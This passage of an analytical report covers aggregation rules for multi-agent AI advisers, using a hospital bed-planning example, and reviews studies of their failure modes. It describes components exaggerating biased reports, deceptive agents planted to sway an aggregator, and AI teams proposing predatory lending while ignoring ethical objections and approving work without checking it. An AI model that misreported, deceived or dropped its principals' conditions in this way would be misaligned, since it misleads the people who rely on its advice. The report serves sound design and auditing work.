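If all three components learn to do this, the forecaster ends up reporting 100 and the cost component 0, so the trend model's report of 50 decides the result, which happens to be right. But in a week when patients need 80 beds, the forecaster and the trend model end up reporting 100 and the cost component 16. The mean is then 72, the best result for the cost component, and even the unbiased trend model has to report 100 to keep the mean from falling lower.

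The median of 42, 50 and 62 is 50. The forecaster would score higher if the median rose, but any report above 50 leaves it unchanged and any report below 50 lowers it. The cost component would score higher if the median fell, but its report can only raise the median or leave it unchanged. The trend model already has its best result. This reasoning holds whatever the others report, so, unlike rivalry, it doesn't require the components to anticipate one another.

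In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin studied rules for participants with single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one best number and does worse as the result moves away from it in either direction. Components with squared losses have such preferences. He considered rules that use only the participants' best numbers, treat everyone alike and never choose a result when another would suit everyone better. He showed that nobody can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule exactly when the rule takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed numbers chosen in advance.

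With three components, adding fixed numbers of 0 and 100 to the reports gives their ordinary median, and adding two zeros gives the lowest report. If the hospital had only the forecaster and the cost component, the manager could take the median of their reports and a fixed 50. Her expected loss would be 0.0089, compared with 0.0833 if she opened 50 beds every week. Letting the cost component decide would reduce the expected loss to about 0.006, but she would need to know that its bias is smaller than the forecaster's.

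A truthful report, in Moulin's sense, is the number of beds the component would most like the manager to open, so it still includes the component's bias. The median removes the incentive to exaggerate further, but it leaves a distortion equal to the middle of the three biases, which is zero in the example. If a second forecaster with a bias of +8 beds replaces the cost component, the reports are 62, 58 and 50, and the manager opens 58. The median fails here because two of the three components are biased in the same direction.

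Dietrich and List prove that the median becomes more likely to be right as a group grows, but only if the members are independent, equally reliable and competent. A member is competent if it has a better than even chance of not overestimating the answer and a better than even chance of not underestimating it, so a forecaster that always adds 12 beds is not competent.

A quantile rule can offset a shared bias by taking the report at a fixed position in the order other than the middle, such as the lowest or the third lowest. Components can manipulate the result no more than they can under the median. With the two forecasters and the trend model, the lowest report is 50, the right answer, but with the original three components it is 42. The manager therefore needs evidence about whether most of the biases are upward or downward before she chooses a quantile other than the median.

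The median is also less accurate than the mean when the components are honest. If three unbiased components have independent, bell-shaped errors of typically 10 beds each, their mean has a typical error of 5.8 beds and their median has one of 6.7. Components may not exploit the mean, either. The language models in *Truthful AI Advisors* reported the truth plus their bias. If this panel's components did the same, the mean would be 51.3. If the components have stopped learning and the manager has estimated their biases from past weeks, she does better by subtracting each bias and averaging the results. The median is safer when components continue to learn from what the panel recommends.

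The median is safe only if the components care about the result and not about whose report produced it. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) models people whose feedback trains a language model and who gain when the system adopts their own answer. Under the median, they all shift their reports towards a common one, because a truthful report might have no chance of being the middle one. The hospital would create the same problem if it paid a supplier each time the adviser used that supplier's forecast.

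### Weights and several numbers at once

Giving a suspect component less weight limits how far it can move a mean. With a weight of 0.1, the forecaster could raise the result by at most 3.8 beds by reporting 100 instead of 62. The weights must come from a source the component cannot influence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises an earlier method for favouring answers from agents that report high confidence, because this assumes a faulty or hostile agent will report its confidence honestly. In the paper's own method, the receiver calculates the confidence instead. The manager could similarly base weights on past accuracy. She can also use fixed weights with a median by counting a trusted component's report twice.

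If the components report several numbers, such as beds and nurses, the manager can take the median of each separately. This coordinate-wise median still gives no component a reason to misreport, according to *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026). For panels of language models that grade other models' work, *RoPoLL* (2026) proposes replacing the mean of their scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. A single corrupted report can move the mean arbitrarily far, but the geometric median can't be moved that far unless at least half of the reports are corrupted. This protects the panel from wild scores, but it doesn't guarantee that a component with a stake in the result will report truthfully.

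### Linked questions and the choice of procedure

Taking the median of each quantity separately can produce answers that contradict one another. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Each expert's figures are consistent. The median output per worker is €106,000 and the median workforce is 26 million, which imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. The hospital would have the same problem if it combined estimates of daily admissions, length of stay and beds this way.

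Majority votes have the same weakness, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed it in 2002. Suppose the manager should open the surge ward only if demand is high and staff are available, and the three components judge as follows.

| | Demand is high | Staff are available | Open the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trend model | Yes | No | No |
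| Cost component | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The system recommends opening the ward if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but it recommends keeping the ward closed if it votes on the conclusion directly. Anyone who chooses between these procedures after seeing the reports is therefore also choosing the advice.

Even a rule chosen in advance favours one side. Any majority that votes to open the ward also accepts both premises, so voting on the premises opens the ward whenever voting on the conclusion does, and sometimes when it doesn't. A supplier that rents out beds would therefore always prefer voting on the premises. Suppose each component is right about each premise 70% of the time, with independent errors. When both premises are true, voting on the premises opens the ward 61% of the time and voting on the conclusion 49%. When only one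 premise is true, voting on the premises wrongly opens the ward 17% of the time and voting on the conclusion 11%. The manager should choose the rule according to whether it is worse for her to open the ward wrongly or to fail to open it when she should.

The two procedures also differ in what a component can gain. When the components vote on the conclusion, the cost component can only vote against opening the ward. When they vote on the premises, the cost component can keep the ward closed by falsely reporting that staff are unavailable, and it is the only component with the rosters.

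Dietrich and List prove that some such defect is unavoidable when three or more judgements are linked in this way. No rule can at once accept every consistent set of reports, always return a consistent answer, treat the components alike, treat opposing positions alike and prevent any component from gaining by misreporting. Treating the components alike is probably the easiest of these conditions to give up when the components are specialised. The hospital can let the component with the best evidence settle each premise, if someone can check that evidence. It would let the cost component answer the question about staff only if the manager could open the rosters herself.

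The way a vote counts ties can matter as much as the choice between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four language models judged whether two AI agents had succeeded in airline and retail conversations. The judges split two against two on 27% of the conversations. When a tie counted as a failure, the panel's estimate of the gap between the agents in retail was off by 0.5 percentage points. When a tie counted as a success, the estimate was 8.3 points too large. All the versions still led to the right decision about the agents. The panel was accurate partly because some judges' distortions happened to be in opposite directions.

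### Pooling probabilities

For a yes-or-no event, components may report probabilities. The linear pool is their average, possibly weighted. The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, so with weights wᵢ that add up to 1,

pooled odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × (odds₂)^w₂ × … × (oddsₙ)^wₙ.

Suppose the forecaster and the trend model each put the chance that patients will need the surge ward at 60%, above the manager's threshold of 50%. The cost component's objective favors keeping the ward closed. With equal weights, the cost component's report affects the pools as follows.

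| Cost component's report | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1% | 40% | 22% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 40% | 6% | 60% |

One component's report can cause the ward to close under either pool, but it can push the combined chance almost to zero only under the logarithmic pool. If a component reports exactly 0% under that pool, the combined chance is also 0%, even if the other components report high chances.

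The logarithmic pool is attractive because it is externally Bayesian. When everyone sees a new piece of evidence, the result is the same whether the components update their probabilities before pooling or the manager updates the pooled probability afterwards. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) shows that a pool with this property must copy one component's report if it also respects unanimity, responds continuously to the reports and leaves no gain from misreporting, with gains measured on a scale of log-ratios.

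The median avoids the problem for a single event but not for several outcomes. Suppose three components forecast whether demand will be low, medium or high, and each gives 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is then 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. Rescaling them to 100% gives a usable answer, but components can then manipulate the result again.

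### What combining outputs can add

So far the components have answered the same question about a number or an event. A system can also combine longer outputs, such as lists of findings, into something that no single model would have produced. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies when this is possible with several copies of one model. The paper describes an output by how much of each of several characteristics it contains. The designer can reward only broader features that mix these characteristics, a restriction that represents the limits of prompting. Each copy produces whatever earns it the most reward within its budget and abilities.

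They identify three ways in which combining outputs can help. One is feasibility expansion, where combining yields an output that the model could not produce by itself. For example, a model might be unable to produce useful material without an equal amount of padding, of either type A or type B. If one copy adds type A and another adds type B, keeping only what their outputs share leaves just the useful material.

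In support expansion, the combined output has a mix of characteristics that no single reward would produce. Suppose a designer wants half a unit each of characteristics A and B. A counts only towards feature 1 and B only towards feature 2, so this mixture scores 0.5 on each feature. A unit of a third characteristic, C, scores 0.6 on each, so a copy rewarded for both features will produce C instead. If the designer rewards one copy for feature 1 and another for feature 2, the copies produce A and B separately, and the designer can add them together.

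Binding-set contraction is less intuitive because it exploits limits on what the model can produce. Suppose this time that the model can produce padding only alongside at least as much useful material. Useful material counts towards each feature at a rate of 0.2, while each type of padding counts fully towards one feature. No reward makes a copy produce only useful material, because replacing half of it with equal amounts of the two types of padding would raise both features from 0.2 to 0.35. But a copy rewarded for one feature produces the padding that counts towards it and, because of the limit, useful material. If two copies are rewarded for different features, keeping only what their outputs share again removes the padding.

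The paper's main negative result covers every other case. When a single copy can produce the combined output, combining can help only if, for every original output, the combined one either has a characteristic the original lacked or is free of a limit the original had reached. This holds however good or poor the prompts are. Meeting the condition isn't always enough, but the paper gives a stricter version that is. It follows that if a model has no such limits on its abilities, keeping only what its outputs share never helps, though adding outputs together still can.

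They illustrated this by asking GPT-4o-mini for lists of paper titles on chosen topics, having the same model classify the titles, and averaging the results over 30 trials. To test support expansion, they allowed prompts to mention only "computer science theory" and "economics". Merging one list from each prompt gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics. The closest any single prompt came was 74% and 0%. When a prompt could name the two narrower topics, one model produced about half of each without any merging, so merging helped only because the prompts were restricted.

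Keeping only shared titles produced smaller gains. One such list was 67% blockchain papers and 22% distributed systems, with no cryptography. The best single prompt gave the same shares of blockchain and cryptography but 39% distributed systems. Another shared list was 87% deep learning with no older language-processing methods, while the best single prompt gave 83% deep learning and 11% older methods. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan report similar results with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini in almost all variations. They built each case to show a particular effect, so the experiment shows that the effects exist in language models but not how often they matter in practice.

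Their copies have no objectives beyond the reward the designer sets. The components in the hospital's system do, and the choice between merging their lists and keeping only shared items affects what they can hide. If the report includes only findings that every component lists, any one component can keep the neighbouring hospital's fifteen free beds out of it by not listing them. If the report includes everything that any component lists, a component can add misleading findings, but the manager can see those and check their sources. Merging is therefore safer for findings with sources she can open, while requiring agreement makes more sense for claims that nobody can check.

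### When a language model writes the synthesis

In many panels, a language model reads the reports and writes the answer without a fixed rule for combining them. Several experiments have tested how a deceptive model placed among honest ones affects that answer.

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a mixture of agents. Three models respond to a question, three more read those responses and write their own, and a seventh, the aggregator, writes the final answer. One test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator could not see the passage and had to rely on the other models. The experimenters had given those models the correct answer. With Mixtral-8x22B as the aggregator and the passage divided among the other models, the system answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. Instructing one model in the second group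 of three to argue for a wrong answer and against the right one reduced that to 44.3%. Mixtral alone, without the passage, scored 37.9%.

That was the most severe case they found. When every agent could read the whole passage and Llama-3.1-70B was the aggregator, one deliberately deceptive agent lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. An agent that argued for a wrong answer because it had been told the answer was correct lowered accuracy only to 96.4%. This second agent is probably the closer match to a component with a biased training reward. Accuracy with one deceptive agent was also higher when the aggregator was larger, at 71.8% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 91.8% with the 405-billion one. Larger aggregators were no more resistant on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended questions. A single deceptive agent cut the system's win rate against a reference model there from 49.2% to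 37.9%, about what the Llama-3.1-70B aggregator achieves alone.

Wolf and colleagues tried four defences against the severe case, none of which requires knowing who the deceiver is.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The aggregator reads all the responses | 44% |
| Cluster and prompt | A program sorts the responses into two groups by similarity and tells the aggregator which is in which | 55% |
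| Dropout and vote | The aggregator answers once for every subset of the responses, and the most common answer wins | 61% |
| Dropout and cluster | The aggregator answers for every subset, a program discards the smaller group of answers, and the aggregator combines the rest | 80% |
| Cluster and filter | A program discards the smaller group of responses before the aggregator reads them | 82% |

On AlpacaEval, the two methods that discard the smaller group restored all of the lost win rate. They treat disagreement with the majority as a sign of deception, which was accurate here because there was one deceiver and the honest agents knew the right answer. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that an honest specialist can be the outlier because it saw information that the others did not. In the hospital, such a filter could remove the only component that knew about the neighbouring hospital's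 beds. With two similarly biased forecasters, it could remove the trend model.

A more recent experiment varied how the deceivers argued and how many there were. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had a representative model read the answers and reasons of five peers before giving its own. Between zero and five of these peers had covert instructions to defend a wrong answer. Most of the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three, so to that extent they behaved like a majority vote.

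The model that combined the peers' answers also responded to how much a peer wrote, which a vote would ignore. With a single deceptive peer, lengthening its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by about 10 percentage points on questions whose text contained enough information to answer them. More capable deceivers lowered accuracy further. Appeals to expertise or logic also swayed the 14-billion-parameter model, though they had no extra effect on the 7-billion-parameter one. Ko and colleagues call for more robust ways to combine answers but did not test any.

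The way the agents communicate can limit the harm. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) made one of three agents adversarial in a test on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. A system that learns which agents should exchange messages lost 2.86 percentage points of accuracy, while three established designs lost between 8.57 and 10. The published percentages are all multiples of one seventieth, so the test may have used as few as 70 questions. If so, the smallest and largest losses differed by only five answers.

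Almost all of the deceivers in these studies had been told to deceive, which probably makes the results worse than an ordinary biased component would. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that models deceived more often when instructed to than when their incentives merely conflicted, whichever model judged the transcripts. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what sways a synthesising model than of how far a typical panel will go wrong. A cautious designer could require every component to report in the same short format and remove any claims the components make about their own expertise, although none of these experiments tested this.

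### Matching the rule to the question

No rule changes what the components are rewarded for, so the choice of rule depends on how they are likely to misreport and on what the manager can check.

| Question | Suitable rule | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A number, from components that still learn from the panel's results | Median | Most components share a bias |
| A number, from fixed components with known biases | Subtract each bias, then take the mean | An update changes a bias |
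| A number, when most components lean the same known way | A lower or higher quantile | The direction is wrong or changes |
| The chance of one event | Median of the probabilities | Most components share a bias, or only one has the decisive evidence |
| A decision that rests on several premises | A vote on premises or on the conclusion, fixed in advance | A component misreports a premise that nobody can check |
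| A list of findings | Merge the lists and keep the sources | The list is too long for the manager to check |
| An open-ended question | A written synthesis, with the original reports attached | The longest or most common argument is wrong |

The hospital's question combines several of these. An ordinary program can calculate the median number of beds and merge the lists of findings. The report writer can then explain the result but cannot change the number. It can still make the number sound more or less certain than it is, so the manager should also see the three original figures. If they are 42, 50 and 62, she can see that they differ by as much as 20 beds, which she could not learn from the median alone.

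## Testing the whole system's advice against a single model's

A designer's choice of structure and aggregation rule relies on a prediction of how the components will behave, which can be wrong. Someone should therefore test the whole system's advice before the manager relies on it. Suppliers may instead offer test results for each component, which are easier to produce.

### What component tests miss

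Suppose the manager asks how many surge beds to open and adds one condition, that the hospital must not postpone any planned operations. An orchestrator has the forecaster estimate how many beds patients will need, the cost component find the cheapest way to staff them, and the report writer produce a clear page of advice. Each does its task well and would pass a test on it. But the cheapest plan takes nurses from the operating theatres, so the hospital would have to postpone operations. The orchestrator never passed on the manager's condition, and none of the three tests would check for it.

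*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when each one works as designed, so checks on the components cannot replace a check on the system.

Agents can also change their answers because of other agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated how opinions spread among agents, using nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions. Each agent tended to follow the majority but also had its own bias towards certain positions. Conformity could push a population of individually aligned agents into a misaligned state that then persisted. Testing one agent alone cannot reveal this effect, because the agent has no majority to follow.

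### A fair comparison with one agent

A more informative test gives the same request and data to the whole system and to a single agent running on the same model. The outage simulation in Strange Loop Canon made this comparison, and only the team of agents lost the cause of the outage.

The comparison measures a difference between two distortions. If the system and the single agent would have the same reference recommendation, r(I), it cancels out:

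E[a | I, system] − E[a | I, single agent] = D(I, system) − D(I, single agent).

The hospital's system recommends 62 beds on average, which is 7 above the reference recommendation. If a single agent recommends 56, the difference between the two is 6 beds. If the single agent also recommended 62, the difference would be zero and the auditor would miss the distortion, so the auditor also needs some cases with known answers.

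Refusals complicate the comparison because a refusal isn't a recommendation. Suppose the single agent declines half of the requests and the system answers all of them. If every refusal gets full marks for ethics, the average score reflects both how often each one answers and what it advises when it does.

Computing effort matters too, since several agents usually process far more text than one. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a team of 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The team found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. Independent agents running the same model found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. The team found about 13 times as many flaws in total, but only about three times as many per token. About half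 of the team's flaws were outside the code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within that code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

Equal budgets also remove much of the advantage that teams seem to have in accuracy. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared teams with single agents on questions that require combining several facts. With the same number of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela also found that faults in standard benchmarks and in the budget controls developers use, particularly those for Gemini 2.5, can exaggerate teams' gains.

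Their theoretical argument uses the data-processing inequality, which limits how much information a report can contain after a hand-off. They assume that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context window, so they expect teams to become competitive when one agent can no longer use its context well, or when the team uses more compute. The hospital's few pages of admissions data would fit easily into one context window, but thousands of patient records might not.

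*PACE* (2026) collects several comparisons that controlled for budget or cost. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that teams were ahead in 42% of comparisons with a single model that answered each question once, but in only 25% when the single model answered repeatedly and took its most common answer. The 25% figure is somewhat unfair to the teams, because the single model's score was the best of several entries. In another comparison, at roughly equal computing effort, debate beat repeated answering by 1.3 percentage points and a mixture of agents beat it by 2.7.

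These studies measure whether answers are correct, so they provide little evidence about advice when goals conflict. In those cases, a team and a single agent could be equally competent and still recommend different things.

### The AI Organizations study

*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams on 12 tasks of this kind. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 was both the single agent and every member of the team.

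Ten of the tasks were consultancy projects. Each was modelled on misconduct, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests, that had led a US federal agency to act. A simulated client asked for a business proposal, and the profitable course conflicted with people's wellbeing. In the team, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the proposal.

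Seven language models from different providers gave every proposal an ethics score and a business score from 1 to 7, and each score was averaged across the models. The ethics score measured adherence to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. For the business score, the graders took the role of a sceptical executive who wanted specific, fast and profitable recommendations. They were also told to judge whether the proposal dealt with the client's problem instead of turning to a more ethical one. This design took business points from agents that offered an ethical alternative, so the two scores conflicted more than they otherwise would have.

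The other two tasks were software projects, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents. One team had to build a system that recommends 50 news articles, scored on total views and the share of misinformation. The other had to design a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. The policy was scored on the cost per patient and the share of sepsis cases it missed. A program can calculate all four scores, so they do not depend on a grader's judgement.

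*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* reports that teams of AI agents scored higher for business and lower for ethics than single agents on all 12 tasks. The difference was very large in a task about a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the single agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team averaged 0.8 and 0.35. In one run, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial education and clearer loan terms. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postal areas, offering them loans that led to repeated refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

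Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the teams for ethics on the seven-point scale. The gap was 2.27 points without the refusals and a few proposals that abandoned the client's request altogether, so these cases explain about a fifth of it. Single agents averaged 6.86 when they refused and 5.75 when they complied. If the teams hardly ever refused, these averages imply that single agents refused in somewhat more than half of their runs, so the 2.27-point gap is based on less than half of their output. Some scenarios may also have led to more refusals than others, in which case the remaining single-agent and team proposals cover different mixes of scenarios.

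Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written each one. The raters were told to judge what would happen if a company carried the proposal out, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents 0.72 and the teams 0.38, while the model graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The gap in the human ratings was about four-fifths as large as the gap in the models' ratings, and it barely changed when the 14 refusals were left out. On individual proposals, the human ratings agreed only moderately with the models' (a rank correlation of 0.57). Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were paid members of the public rather than specialists in ethics, so the ratings support the direction of the result better than its exact size.

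The study matched computing effort only loosely, by allowing the single coding agent more iterations, and the teams also tried a wider variety of methods. In the sepsis task, single agents mostly gave the model plain instructions without worked examples, whereas the teams tried several other approaches. The teams found most of the cheapest policies, which also missed the most cases. A single agent with enough computing effort to search as widely might have found some of these policies too.

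### How conditions and objections disappeared

The transcripts contain two main explanations for the lower ethics scores. First, a condition can be lost when a task is divided among agents. In one run of the news task, the agent that wrote the evaluation script had received no instructions about misinformation, and it devised a strategy that maximised misinformation. It then asked for approval from a second agent, which had written a more balanced method. The second agent approved the script without mentioning the conflict.

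Another run failed in a similar way. The team's documentation listed limiting misinformation as a goal, but a different agent wrote code that ranked articles higher the more misleading they appeared. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's 50 recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's. The team's articles had 4.1 million views, and the single agent's had 2.7 million.

In the consultancy, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, worked without considering the whole proposal. The single agent had to read the entire request and nearly always discussed the ethical problem.

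The second explanation is that objections did not reach the final proposal. Agents that ignored ethics often also ignored emails from agents that raised concerns. If an agent refused to take part, the others stopped writing to it and sent their contributions elsewhere, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mostly from agents that had cooperated. If five agents each refused 60% of the time, independently, and the work continued as long as one cooperated, the team would refuse only 8% of the time. Copies of one model would often refuse the same requests, so the real effect is probably smaller.

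Some objections remained in a weaker form. Agents trained to be helpful tended to accommodate one another, so they added a warning or a compliance plan to a harmful proposal instead of rejecting it. The client received the harmful recommendation along with the warning or plan.

Cemri and colleagues found related failures in a much larger collection of transcripts. Their taxonomy, published in 2025 as *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and known as MAST, covers 1,642 transcripts from seven software frameworks and lists 14 kinds of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines its three categories:

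- System design issues include agents that violate their task or role, and tasks with no clear point at which to stop.
- Inter-agent misalignment means a breakdown in coordination, such as ignoring another agent's input. It does not require conflicting values.
- Task verification covers missing or incorrect checks of the results.

The lost misinformation condition resembles the first category, the ignored emails the second, and the careless approval of the script the third. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an early edition of the taxonomy, based on just over 200 transcripts, attributed about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures to these categories. But *Maat* (2026) notes that the percentages have changed between revisions, so an auditor should use the taxonomy as a checklist, not to predict how often each failure will occur.

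Some entries on that checklist are also hard to spot. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own transcripts and reported withheld information at 0.8%. Readers can recognise withheld information only if they know what information the agent had, so a low count from transcripts alone is weak evidence that agents rarely withhold information.

Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends their taxonomy of failures to agents that serve different principals and keep their information private, a setup closer to a system whose components come from different suppliers. Some of the failures it lists have no counterpart in the earlier taxonomy, such as when an agent has a capability that the others never discover.

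*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar problems in forecasting teams. In one prediction, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, a chain of agents gave a confident probability although the later ones never checked that the evidence had any substance. These are individual cases, but an adviser on surge beds could easily fail in the same ways.

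### Reviewers and reorganisation

An obvious remedy is to add a reviewer. Shen and colleagues say in their introduction that review does not solve the problem, but their appendices describe no experiment that tests this claim, and their conclusion leaves monitoring agents to future work. They do report that the reviewers already in the software teams performed poorly because they tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

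Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a first-hand account of working with such models, reports that using a separate instance of the model as a reviewer helps but has systematic limitations. Its author also thinks that models' ability to make their work look good is improving faster than their ability to do good work, especially where the work is hard to check. A reviewer that never sees the original request is even less likely to help, because it cannot notice when one of the request's conditions has been dropped.

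Reorganising the team did not help either. Shen and colleagues generated 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, varying who reported to whom, which roles existed and who could email whom. They also gave some agents prompts that encouraged them to ignore ethics. The share of these agents affected the scores much more than the structure did, and even a few lowered a team's ethics score without a proportional gain in its business score. In the software tasks, Opus 4.1 teams of two, four and eight agents all scored between about 0.75 and 0.85 for ethics, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent, so dividing the work at all seems to have mattered more than the number of agents.

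### Models with a smaller gap or none

The result depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months after Opus 4.1. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, with both scored from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
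| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | No significant change | No significant change |

With the newer model, both gaps nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, the single agent's ethics score rose by 0.21 and the team's by a similar amount, so the gap remained. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.5 had additional alignment training, because Anthropic reported testing it for safety in tasks involving email. That would fit the consultancy result, since those agents communicate by email, but it doesn't explain why the gap also narrowed in the sepsis task but not in the news task.

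Averages also hide some bad runs. In two consultancy scenarios, one about a car plant and one about an election, Opus 4.5 teams occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

The GPT models showed no consistent gap, for different reasons. GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics both alone and in a team, so the team could not score much lower. GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails or to format them correctly, and its teams were less effective than a single agent. Neither result means that teams of these models give good advice. For Sonnet 4, another Claude model, the main text reports gaps about as large as for Opus 4.1. The appendix reports similar business scores for teams and single agents, but notably lower ethics scores for the teams when their prompts told them to ignore ethics.

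The summary's title, that AI organisations *can be* less aligned, therefore fits the evidence better than the paper's title, that they are.

### Whose objective the advice served

A lower ethics score does not necessarily mean the advice was distorted, because the consultancy graders measured how well it followed the developer's specification, not how well it served the client. The bank had asked for 25% more profit from lending within 18 months, and the team's proposal served that request better than the single agent's refusal did. If the bank cared only about profit, the single agent's advice would be the more distorted of the two.

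The bank's full objective is probably broader than its request. Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle a discriminatory lending case, and a bank that wants to avoid such a case, or doesn't want to exploit its customers, would be worse off with the team's advice. The study can't show what a real bank would want, because its client was simulated and had no objective beyond the written request. The advice would harm borrowers whatever the bank wants, so undistorted advice can still be dangerous to people other than the principal.

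The software tasks are better evidence of distortion because the instructions stated both goals. The news request asked for more than five million views with misinformation below 5%. In the run with the faulty ranking code, both the team and the single agent exceeded the client's misinformation limit, the team by far more. Both also fell short of the target for views.

The agents in these teams had no hidden commercial interest. They ran on the same model, and in the main experiments their prompts gave them different jobs without telling them to ignore ethics. The results are therefore evidence about components whose objectives are narrow tasks, but they don't show how far advice would move if a component were trained on a reward like the forecaster's.

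### A test protocol for the hospital

The auditor should first write down the manager's objective, including conditions such as the ban on postponing operations. Without a written objective, she would face the same uncertainty as in the bank example. She should also decide at the start how to count refusals. She can report the share of requests each version refuses, then compare the advice only on cases both versions answer.

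She then needs cases with known answers. Past weeks are useful, but the number of beds patients needed also depended on chance, so good advice can look wrong. Constructed cases avoid this problem. Anthropic used "hidden profile" tests, in which the facts that every agent has point to the wrong choice and each agent's private facts point to the right one. Groups of four discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, while the other models' groups did so in 17 to 36%. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so the weaker groups' errors were systematic.

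In the hospital's version, every component would receive data showing that flu admissions are rising, which alone would suggest 70 beds. Only the forecaster would be told that most of the new patients came from one nursing home whose outbreak has ended, and only the cost component would be told that a neighbouring hospital can take fifteen patients. Together, the three facts would imply 50 beds. A system that recommends 70 has failed to combine the information its components hold.

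A second kind of case tests whether the system relies too readily on false reports. Anthropic gave an agent reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate, with enough overlap among the reports to expose the lies. As that rate rose, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The auditor could add 20 beds to the forecaster's report when the other components have data that contradict it. If the recommendation rises by 5 beds, a quarter of the added error has reached the manager. The auditor should run both kinds of case, because a system that discounts reports more readily may resist false ones better but also ignore a component that is right when the others are wrong.

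Three versions of the adviser should each answer every case several times. Suppose the known answer is 55 beds and their average answers are as follows.

| Version | Average recommendation |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the data and the whole system's computing budget | 56 |
| The full system, with every component prompted to serve the manager's objective | 58 |
| The full system as built | 62 |

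The components' own objectives then account for about 4 of the 7 excess beds, and dividing the work accounts for about 2. The single agent also makes the remaining 1-bed error, either because it lacks skill or because it has an objective of its own. If a component's bias comes from training, a new prompt may not remove it, in which case the comparison with the second version will understate the effect of the objectives. The auditor could instead run one general-purpose model in every role, as Shen and colleagues did.

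The number of cases she needs depends on the size of the effect she wants to detect. If the gap between two versions varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 8 beds, the average gap over 64 cases has a standard error of 1 bed. For conditions that the advice must never break, she should count violations instead of averaging them. Sixty runs without a violation are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%, so detecting rare failures takes many more runs. She should also list the worst recommendations separately and break the results down by quiet and busy weeks.

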